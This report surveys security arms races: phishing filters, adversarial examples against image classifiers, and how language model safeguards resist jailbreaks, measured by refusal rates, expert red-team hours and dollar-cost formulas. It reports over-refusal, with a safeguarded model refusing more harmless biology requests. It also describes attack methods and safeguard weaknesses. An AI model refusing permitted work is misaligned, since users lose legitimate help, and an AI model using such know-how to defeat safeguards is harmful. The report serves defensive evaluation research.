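Defenders lack most of these advantages against targeted phishing. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive or a supplier and persuades an employee to send money or confidential records. Suppose one delivered message in 10,000 succeeds and brings in $50,000. Even if filters block 99.9% of the messages, the criminal earns $5,000 on average per million sent, more than 60 times the $80 that spammers for hire charged in 2008. The same block rate would put a pill seller out of business. One success would bring in more than eight times the price of the $6,000 phishing kit. Storm's operators would have needed to send about 760 million messages to take in $50,000.

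The messages contain little that a content filter can detect. Microsoft found that between 87% and 92% of first messages in such frauds were generic, such as "Are you at your desk?" Graham had predicted that filters would force spammers to write bland messages, which would ruin their sales. Bland messages still work in this kind of fraud because the criminal makes the request only after the employee replies.

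Reputation data can also arrive too late. On 1 June 2026 one automated campaign reached more than 67,000 people at over 42,000 organisations in less than three hours. Some of the messages asked staff to redirect an executive's salary to another bank account. They contained no malicious link or attachment, and they passed SPF and DKIM because the sender had set up authentication for their own domain. Even a blacklist as fast as the 2008 one, which had a median delay of 1.5 hours, might have missed the first half of the campaign.

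AI makes it easier to tailor such messages to their targets. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared AI-written messages based on people's public social media posts with real phishing messages that people had reported. The AI-written ones scored 75–92% on personalisation and the real ones 8.6%. According to SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails*, Microsoft put the click rate at 54% for AI-written phishing and 12% for ordinary phishing. Neither comparison measures how many messages a filter would stop, but both suggest that each message a filter misses is becoming more dangerous.

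Providers and police can sometimes go after the services that phishers depend on. In March 2026 Microsoft led an operation against Tycoon2FA, which sold phishing tools to other criminals. The service's volume fell from an average of 15.1 million messages a month in late 2025 to 1.2 million in June, and no replacement of similar size had appeared by then. But Tycoon2FA had accounted for less than 1% of the phishing that Microsoft detected. Meanwhile, attackers were using Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat and calling service, more than before, and weekly malicious call attempts there reached nearly ten times their mid-2025 level.

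A company therefore needs a check that still works after a message gets through, such as requiring staff to confirm any change of bank details by calling a number already on file.

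## Image classifiers and adversarial examples

Spammers attack filters to make money, but the contest over image classifiers took place mostly among researchers, some of whom proposed defences while others broke them. Both sides published their results, so their contest is one of the best-documented arms races in security.

In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini showed AI alignment researchers a photograph of a tabby cat that a leading classifier had labelled correctly with 88% confidence. He then showed a copy with small changes to its pixels. It looked the same to a person, but the classifier labelled it guacamole with 99% confidence. The copy is an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Carlini said that nobody was going to use this particular attack in practice. The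 example mattered because it pointed to a weakness in machine learning models generally.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example". The researchers created one from every image they tried, on every network they studied. Some of these images also fooled networks trained on entirely different images. When the researchers instead added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a classifier still got half of them right. It got none of the adversarial examples right, although those had been changed far less. A classifier can therefore cope well with accidental distortion and still fail against someone who searches for its mistakes.

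### The ε-bounded problem

To measure robustness, researchers have to decide which changes an attacker may make. If someone paints a dog over the cat, a classifier that answers "dog" has made no mistake. Most researchers settled on a simple rule, that no pixel may change by more than a small amount ε. For an image x with the correct label y, a classifier f is robust if

f(x + r) = y for every r with |rᵢ| ≤ ε for all i

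Here r lists the change to each pixel value. A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images for which this condition holds.

The usual test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, with ε = 8/255. This means the attacker may change each of a pixel's three colour values, which range from 0 to 255, by at most eight. A picture contains 3,072 such values, with up to 17 options for each, so it has up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted versions. Nobody can check them all, so researchers search for one that the classifier gets wrong.

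The problem is narrow, but researchers agree on which alterations count and on whether a label is wrong. It also favours the attacker, because researchers usually assume the attacker has a full copy of the classifier and can test it without limit or penalty.

### Published defences and later tests

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. Its attacks broke six completely, reducing their accuracy to 9% or less, and one partly. All seven had made the attacker's search harder without removing the classifier's mistakes. The nine were all the defences at the conference that were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access but had no mathematical proof, so the result is close to a true failure rate for such defences.

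Poor testing seemed to explain the failures, since hardly any defence papers in 2017 had included tests against adaptive attackers. By 2020 nearly all of them did. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then chose thirteen recent defences to cover a range of ideas, and broke all thirteen. In most cases they reduced the model's accuracy to that of a baseline model. They needed no new techniques, and all but one of the defence teams acknowledged that the attacks worked. Many of the teams had tested their defence by reusing an attack adapted to an earlier one.

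Breaking a defence sometimes took very little effort. In the talk, Carlini changed one character in the published code of a defence from a top security conference that year, and the defence's accuracy under attack fell to 5%.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, found 1,652 papers that might concern defences and counted over thirty published defences that later analysis had shown to be ineffective. The others haven't necessarily held up. Researchers get little credit for breaking a single defence, so most may never have had a serious outside test. A 2020 study retested more than 50 defended models with a standard set of attacks. According to Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, it found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

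### Adversarial training and its price

The two defences in the 2018 study that did not rely on hiding mistakes both used adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples. The better one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, in line with what its designers had claimed.

The idea is almost as old as the problem. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used it to reduce a network's errors on a standard test of handwritten digits. The later version chooses the network's parameters θ to solve

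min over θ of the average of [ max over permitted r of L(f_θ(x + r), y) ]

The loss L measures how wrong an answer is. For each training image, a program searches for the permitted change that makes the network most wrong (the "max" step), then adjusts the network to do better on the altered image (the "min" step). As the network improves, the program has to find new alterations, so the training is itself a small arms race. The search typically takes ten steps per image, so each round of training takes nine times as much computation as usual (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*).

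Adversarial training helps a great deal. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defences with a standard set of attacks, lists an undefended model that correctly classifies 94.78% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 0% of attacked ones. The best adversarially trained model correctly classifies 93.68% of ordinary images and 73.71% of attacked ones.

Papers on robust models rarely report how accurate an ordinary model would have been. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 98 robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary ones. On unaltered images, the robust models were on average 12 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model, which scores 99.5%, and 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary models with the same or a similar design. The ten most robust models were still about six points less accurate than the best ordinary model.

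A robust classifier is less accurate on unaltered images and helps only when someone attacks. Suppose the owner must choose between the best ordinary model and the best robust one, and assume the ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the robust model is better only if attackers have altered more than about 7% of the images it receives. If a mistake under attack is a hundred times as harmful as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about one image in 1,300. A company that sorts holiday photographs would hardly ever choose the robust model, but one that screens for banned material might.

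Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. Talluri describes a test of 16 models against nine kinds of attack. When the attacker could choose the most damaging kind, the models did worse than random guessing.

### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that no permitted change to a given image can alter the label the classifier assigns it. In one approach, a program calculates the range of values that each layer of the network can produce under the permitted changes. If the correct class scores highest across the whole range of outputs, the image is certified.

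RobustBench includes a 2020 model whose certificates guarantee 32.24% accuracy under attack. The standard attacks reduce its accuracy to 32.64%, so the true figure must lie between the two, a range of less than half a percentage point. But the model classifies only 44.73% of ordinary images correctly, less than half the rate of an undefended model.

Another approach, randomised smoothing, works with larger networks. A program adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. A small change to the image can't shift the vote by much. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the correct class wins with probability p, no change smaller than

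R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can overturn the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. R measures the straight-line distance between two images across all their pixel values, on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, R is about 0.58. An attacker who moves every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by the permitted 8/255 covers a distance of about 1.74, three times as far. More noise can extend the guarantee, but it also makes the copies harder to classify.

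In his 2022 slides *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini said the result that had surprised him most was certified robustness on ImageNet, a much larger and harder image collection. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that certified guarantees still typically cover only changes too small for people to notice, and require a lot of extra computation. It concludes that no existing defence satisfactorily combines provable guarantees with scalability and practical robustness.

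### The record on CIFAR-10

RobustBench shows how the best accuracy under attack has changed:

| Year of the record | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on ordinary images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% |

In the talk, given around 2024, Carlini said that progress up to 2020 had looked roughly linear, and that someone extending the line would have expected about 90% by the time he spoke. Instead, he said, the field had plateaued. That was slightly too harsh, since the record rose by almost eight points between 2020 and 2024, but it had risen by almost 22 points in the two years before 2020.

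In April 2026 the leaderboard's top entry was still the one from 2024, and Bunzel's survey, published in July, found no CIFAR-10 entries from after 2024. A later entry from 2024 seemed to set a new record of 75.28%, until an adaptive attack reduced its score to 73.10%. The leaderboard can't prove that progress has stopped, because someone may have a better model and not have submitted it.

Bartoldson and colleagues, who hold the record, explain why more computing power alone won't help much. They trained their best model on 300 million synthetic images, using more than 10²¹ operations. Based on how accuracy rose with model size and data, they predict that it will level off near 90%. They also predict that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

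People also score only about 90% on the attacked images. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues found that about a tenth of the altered pictures no longer fitted their original label, so people marked wrong on them were arguably right. Part of the benchmark is therefore impossible to solve, and the record, though about 26 points below a perfect score, is only about 16 points below human performance.

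### What researchers and owners gave up

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) says that the field has shifted towards large language models while even "toy" problems, such as defending against small pixel changes, remain largely unsolved. Nobody had proved the image problem impossible when much of the field moved on.

Many researchers still work on it, though. Waseda University's *New pages* reports that Carlini's list of papers on adversarial examples had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025. The university has continued the list with an automatic classifier and had added 2,806 papers by September 2026. But fewer people now expect one of these papers to contain a classifier that nobody can fool.

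Few owners of deployed systems seem to have relied on adversarial robustness as their main barrier, so they had less to abandon. In slides from 2022, Carlini asked "Who even is the adversary here?" and called for more attacks and defences on practical systems. There is little public evidence about how companies protect their image classifiers. In the better-documented cases of spam and CAPTCHAs, defenders added other protections instead of waiting for a perfect classifier or puzzle.

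### Carlini's advice to alignment researchers

Carlini gave the talk to warn alignment researchers, who faced a similar problem with jailbreaks. He said that researchers had written over nine thousand papers in ten years and made very limited progress on a task that any five-year-old can do. He advised his audience to avoid any problem that they couldn't solve without also solving adversarial examples. A developer who promises that no input will ever get a model to explain how to build a bomb has probably chosen such a problem. The developer can avoid it by aiming instead to make most attackers give up or get caught.

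Less work went into defence than the number of papers on adversarial examples suggests. When Carlini and colleagues searched those papers for defences, only about a sixth seemed to concern defence. Carlini also conceded that the field may have made the problem too hard by giving the attacker complete access to the model. A company that keeps its model's parameters private faces a weaker attacker.

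Carlini still saw a use for studying the worst case, because if a determined attacker can't make a model misbehave, it won't misbehave by chance either. The reverse doesn't follow, as the noisy digits showed, so a successful jailbreak is weak evidence that a model will cause the same harm by accident.

When someone in the audience asked whether text would be easier to defend than images, Carlini agreed that it might be. An image can have a million continuously varying values, while a text might have a thousand words, each chosen from about 100,000. That still allows about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, and the attacker doesn't have to stay within a distance ε of any of them.

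Carlini worried more about evaluation. He could tell within two days whether an image defence worked, but he didn't think anyone knew how to do this for a language model. Rando and colleagues give one reason, which is that automated searches consistently found the worst cases for image classifiers, but human experts were still finding better attacks on language models than automated methods did. The result of testing a language model's defence therefore depends heavily on who runs the test and how long they keep trying.

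## How well language model safeguards resist jailbreaks

No quick, reliable test of resistance to jailbreaks exists, so developers and outside testers measure it in several ways. Some calculate the share of known attacks that a model refuses. Others record how many hours an expert needs to find a new attack, or estimate what the search costs in dollars. A model can do well on one measure and badly on another, often because the testers gave the attacker different amounts of freedom.

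### Known attacks and new ones

On a fixed list of attacks, a model can improve enormously from one version to the next. OpenAI tested Astra and two older models on a set of jailbreaks that automated attackers had written to get past earlier GPT models. The table gives the share of attacks that each model refused, OpenAI reports:

| Type of request | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
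| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The older models scored so badly partly because the attackers had designed these prompts to beat models like them. A set of prompts chosen because they beat Astra would make Astra look weak too. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in Astra's training, which reduces the risk that Astra did well only because it had been trained against the same attacks. OpenAI also tested the models without the classifiers that protect them in ordinary use.

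Even a model with a high score may eventually comply with a persistent attacker. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the cybersecurity attacks. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 30 would have about a 93% chance of avoiding a refusal at least once, though the answer would still have to get past the classifiers.

Attackers aren't limited to the fixed lists of known attacks used to test defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated 12 published defences, most of them with success rates above 90%, where the original papers had reported rates near zero. Tramèr and colleagues had found much the same with image classifiers five years earlier. A defence may score well on a fixed list only because its designers built it to stop those attacks. A low score is more informative, because a model that fails against old attacks will also fail against someone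 who can invent new ones. Fixed lists are therefore useful for finding weak models and for checking that an update hasn't reintroduced an old vulnerability.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced Anthropic's classifiers, which are the subject of some of the most detailed public evidence on a deployed type of defence. Building them starts with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the classifiers should block and what they should allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked topics include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. The allowed topics, which include school chemistry and the properties of household products, keep the classifiers from blocking everything that mentions a dangerous substance.

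The researchers turn these rules into training data in four steps:

1. A language model without training to refuse writes requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Programs multiply these examples by translating and rephrasing them and combining them with known jailbreaks.
3. Another program writes new attacks based on descriptions of old ones.
4. The researchers add harmless requests from contractors, to reduce false refusals.

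Developers train one classifier on requests and another on answers. If a new danger appears, they can add a rule and generate new examples within the same system. Mail providers get examples of spam from user reports, but someone who has just obtained harmful help from a model is unlikely to report it.

The output classifier works while the model is still writing. After each token, which is a word or part of a word, it estimates

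pₜ = P(the full answer is harmful, given its first t tokens)

and it stops the answer as soon as pₜ exceeds a threshold. One mistaken spike is enough to cut off a harmless answer, and the system can't take the decision back. Sharma and colleagues therefore found it better to train the classifier on its highest estimate so far than on each estimate separately.

The researchers tested two versions of the safeguard. For the first, they invited 405 people to find a single method that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with rewards of up to $15,000. The participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it, with a central estimate of 4,720. None of them got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model gives, and nobody got more than six with similar detail to the unguarded model. One report appeared to be a complete success,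 but the researchers traced it to a fault in the surrounding software, which released up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

The first version of the classifiers, which people tried to jailbreak, refused far more requests than later versions did. The second version, which covered chemical weapons, was more practical. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. It also cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts that it hadn't seen in training from 86% to less than 5%. Because this version faced only automated tests, the results don't quite show that a practical defence can withstand human attackers.

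### A cheaper second generation

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's continued attacks on its own design in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Red-teamers tried to get each of four systems to answer eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

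Red-teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in a system of the 2025 type. Four of them worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours each to find. The system was vulnerable partly because it used one classifier to check requests and another to check answers, and an answer can look harmless without the question. The researchers replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier" that checks both together. Red-teamers found about half as many vulnerabilities per attempt in the new system, but it needed 50% more computation.

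To save computation, they split the work into two stages. A cheap classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better one. Because the first stage doesn't refuse anything itself, the researchers can set it to be oversensitive. In the final version, the first stage is a probe of the model's internal activity, like the ones Google developed for Gemini. It passes on about 5.5% of traffic, and the system then judges those exchanges by a combined score:

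final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe and the classifier works better than using either alone, and better than combining two text classifiers, because the probe's mistakes are less similar to the classifier's.

| System | Computation, relative to the 2025 type | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
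| 2025 type | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but the numbers are too small to show that it is the hardest to break. Red-teamers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, and at the previous system's rate they would have found between one and two on average. Even at the rate of the 2025 type, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence is much stronger for the reduction in computation, by a factor of nearly 30, and for the low refusal rate. Anthropic measured that rate on a month of real traffic as one request in 2,000, and some of those refusals were presumably correct.

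The red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding an attack that worked on all eight questions. Participants in the reward programme hadn't found one for the previous system either, but Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, employs experts to attack leading models, usually in cooperation with the companies that make them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that these experts had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested. Some systems took much longer to jailbreak than others. An expert needed 10 minutes to get answers about biological misuse from one system, using a weakness that was already public. A system released six months later took over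 7 hours and required a new attack.

The UK government presented this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations, but the figure compares two systems in one of the best-defended subjects. Xander Davies, who leads the Institute's red team, gave a more mixed picture in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025). Davies said that getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, while getting other harmful content took 10 minutes, and that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Davies also said that the latest models from different companies varied, with some taking about 30 minutes to break and others about 5 hours.

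More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. In a public competition that the Institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, a model's score on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. The Institute thinks resistance depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into its defences. That would also explain why biology, where companies have invested heavily, is much better protected than other subjects.

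These times are hard to translate into the effort an ordinary attacker would need. For tests of its biology safeguards, OpenAI gave the Institute's team its internal policies, the reasoning of its safety monitors, unreleased prototypes and versions of the model without some guardrails. It also switched off some protections and enforcement. An outsider would have none of these advantages, and the Institute expects a novice would need far longer than its experts. But a novice could avoid that work by using a jailbreak an expert has shared.

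The 2026 figures mostly concern hacking. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the Institute's team got OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips in about six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, probably about the same test, adds that the jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including when the model acted as an agent over several turns. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* reports that the Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before the next model, GPT-5.6, was released, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and took measures against them.

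These results are not directly comparable with the 7 hours from 2025, which was for biology, so they don't show that progress has stopped. They do show that experts at the UK AI Security Institute could still break a leading company's newest safeguards within a working day. In February 2026, the Institute also announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such methods spread, hours of human work will become a less useful measure of how hard a model is to break, and the cost of computation will become a more useful one.

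### The price of a universal jailbreak

The research nonprofit FAR.AI tried to measure jailbreak resistance in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks on four companies' flagship models in June and July 2026. They wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests that outside experts had reviewed, and half were more general but plainly harmful.

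For the attacks, they collected 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 candidates. A program assembled 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. Trying every candidate on every request would have taken 540,000 attempts per model, so they narrowed the field in three rounds for each model and domain:

1. A candidate had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests.
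2. It then had to work on at least 12 of 24 new ones.
3. If it worked on at least 75% of all 72 requests, which means 54, they called it a universal jailbreak.

The high threshold excludes attacks that succeed by luck or only on certain questions. It suits a threat such as weapon-making, where a person needs help with many steps and can't use a new jailbreak for each one. But it also excludes an attack that works on 50 of the 72 requests, which many attackers would find useful.

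In practice the threshold is even higher, because the automated graders missed many successes. Compared with human judges, they wrongly counted only 2.3% of failed attacks as successful, but they missed 23.6% of the attacks that had worked. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology the graders missed a third of successful attacks, so even an attack that never failed would score only 67% on average. The misses can't be spread that evenly, since ten attacks did pass the threshold in biology against an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, the graders may be part of the reason the leaderboard shows no universal jailbreaks in biology for any of the four flagship models.

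Timm and colleagues calculated the cost of a universal jailbreak in two ways. The simpler method divides what they spent on random attacks against a model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. For xAI's Grok 4.5, they found 63 at an average of $58 each, which implies a total of about $3,700.

A real attacker needs only one jailbreak but has to make sure that it is reliable. The second method therefore imagines someone who gives each candidate a quick screening, tests the survivors thoroughly and stops at the first that passes. The expected cost is

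cost = c × [K₁ + s(K₂ − K₁)] × (N / W) × r

Here c is the price of one attempt, K₁ is the number of attempts in the screening (8), K₂ is the number in the thorough test (103), and s is the share of candidates that survive the screening. N is the number of candidates and W is the number expected to pass both tests, so the attacker must try N/W candidates on average to find one that passes both. The factor r corrects for near-duplicates, which make a list of successes look more varied than it is.

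Suppose an attempt costs 20 cents, one candidate in ten survives the screening, one in twenty passes both tests, and r is 2. The attacker then makes an average of 17.5 attempts on each candidate, tries the equivalent of 40 candidates, and pays $140 in total.

If no candidate works, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues then replace W with 3, using a statistical rule of thumb that if 1,000 random candidates all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 candidates of that kind would work. Setting W to 3 gives a minimum cost of about $14,200.

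| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost, random attacks | Estimated cost of finding one, by domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102–206; biology over $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307–581; biology over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14,200 in every domain |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14,200 in every domain |

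The gap between the two pairs of models is too large to be explained by the method. When Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions, the dollar figures changed considerably but the ranking stayed the same. A newer model did not necessarily do better. Random attacks found more universal jailbreaks overall in Grok 4.5 than in Grok 4.3, although Grok 4.5 had none in biology, where Grok 4.3 had ten. Timm and colleagues attribute the two strongest models' results to more than a year of work on layered defences, and argue that the other companies could copy publicly described methods.

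The $14,200 minimum partly reflects how long FAR.AI searched. If the researchers had tried twice as many candidates and still found nothing, it would have roughly doubled without any change to the models. The true cost of this kind of search could be far higher, or infinite. The low prices apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and they leave out wages and the risk of an account ban. Skill also makes a large difference. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones, so an expert would probably succeed on the first or second try.

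FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost for Grok's cyber domain at $24, while the second method gives $206. The announcement also says $58 is enough for an attack that works across every domain tested. This overstates the technical result, which counts attacks that are universal within just one domain and includes none in biology.

### The same models against adaptive attackers

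The leaderboard's most important limit is that its attacks don't adapt. Timm and colleagues left out methods that repeatedly query a model and use its responses to improve the attack, because running them across the whole test would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the strongest models. They also tested only chat, with at most a few scripted follow-up messages, and didn't test models that use tools to carry out long tasks.

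Other testers had recently broken the models that withstood the leaderboard's tests. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.5, an older model, but the UK Institute had one that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI supplied. The Institute had also broken GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before its release. The US government restricted Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after it became public, because of a jailbreak for hacking. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that access returned on 1 July, with the jailbreak addressed. FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later.

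The findings are compatible, since the companies had time to fix the particular weaknesses before FAR.AI's tests. But they suggest that a skilled attacker who adapts may pay much less than the leaderboard's minimum of $14,200. If the Institute's experts charged $300 an hour, the six hours they reportedly needed would cost $1,800, about an eighth as much. Their special access might explain some of the difference.

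There is also no agreement on how severe a jailbreak must be before a company should hold a model back. Forkast points out that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly even though the Institute's findings suggested that the model's jailbreaks were potentially more severe than those that got Fable 5 restricted.

OpenAI's tests of Astra, published in September 2026, gave attackers more freedom than FAR.AI's did. Four private red-teaming organisations could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attempt, which ordinary users can't. None of them found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own search, which could also use the model's private reasoning and the company's internal policies, found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and OpenAI took measures against them.

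One part of that search used an estimated 200,000 hours on A100-class chips, counting only the model under attack. At an illustrative $1.50 an hour, that would cost $300,000. OpenAI doesn't report how much of the search came before the first success, so this figure isn't the price of a jailbreak. OpenAI still thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, and it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find.

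Astra's stronger safeguards also block more legitimate biology work. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, found that a safeguarded version of Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. In OpenAI's own biology test, the share of harmless requests refused rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. These rates aren't directly comparable to Anthropic's 0.05%, because they come from tests made up of biology questions, while Anthropic's figure covers all of its traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons.

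### The quality of a jailbroken model's answers

A jailbreak that gets a model to comply can also make it worse at the task. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but it scored 49% under one type of jailbreak and 32.3% under another, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Someone trying to build a weapon who couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones would get little help from the second jailbreak, and might be worse off for trusting it.

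If every jailbreak damaged a model's performance this much, safeguards would protect people even when they failed. But the two attacks did very different amounts of damage, which worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers can find jailbreaks that do less. The UK Institute's experts seem to have found some, as they report that their universal jailbreaks get answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. According to Penligent, the jailbreaks they found for GPT-5.6 also appeared not to lower its scores on public hacking tests.

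The loss may also shrink as models improve. Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the answers they collected were accurate, but they cite a 2026 paper by Zhu, Wang and colleagues, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, which they say found that this "jailbreak tax" disappears in more capable models. They warn developers not to rely on it for safety.

A test that only counts compliant answers can therefore exaggerate the danger of a clumsy jailbreak, but it is less likely to do so for a strong model and a skilled attacker. For hacking, OpenAI measures the jailbroken model's ability directly. When a jailbreak gets Astra to do something the safeguards should block, testers run the jailbroken model on ExploitBench, which measures how well it can write working exploits, and use the result to rate the jailbreak's severity.

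## Monitoring accounts and restricting access to AI models

Someone who tries hundreds of jailbreaks needs an account and risks losing it. FAR.AI's cost estimates leave out this risk, but developers increasingly rely on it. They monitor accounts over time and reserve some of their models' most dangerous capabilities for vetted customers.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research. After public release, it relies on alignment (training the model to behave as intended), classifiers and investigations after the event. Refusal training is part of alignment, so OpenAI hasn't abandoned refusals, but it now lists investigations of users beside them. It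 also counts vetted access as a protection, because vetting limits what attackers can use.

Withholding a model is the strictest form of access control. EconoTimes reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage, and that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its standards.

### Vetted access for security work

Security teams often have to show that a flaw can be exploited in order to fix it, but criminals also want working exploits. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's public models block most cybersecurity work for this reason. Customers who pass Anthropic's checks get the same or stronger models with fewer blocks.

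In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to a group of organisations that secure critical software, under a scheme called Project Glasswing, instead of releasing it to the public. A separate programme served vetted security professionals. In October Anthropic merged the two and created three levels of access. Blanco (2026) writes in *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso* that applicants have to show who they are and what they do. 정 (2026) adds in *앤트로픽, AI 보안검증 확대⋯전력망·금융망까지* that Glasswing's members moved to the highest level automatically, while Anthropic and the US government together check new applicants for that level.

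In August 2026, OpenAI split its Daybreak programme into a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for work that resembles an attack, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Red work includes penetration testing, in which a team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for this work, to a small group of Red customers (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). The software directory TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026) lists the login requirements.

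| Programme | Who qualifies | What it unlocks | Checks and remaining limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Defense | Public bodies, companies and universities that run security operations or analyse flaws | Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 with fewer blocks | Proof of identity and work |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Teams that test defences by attacking them | The same models, for simulated attacks too | Tasks that could cause large-scale damage stay restricted |
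| Anthropic, Specialized | A few organisations that test the protection of power grids, aviation, telecoms, bank transfers or government networks | The same models, for that testing | Joint checks with the US government for new applicants |
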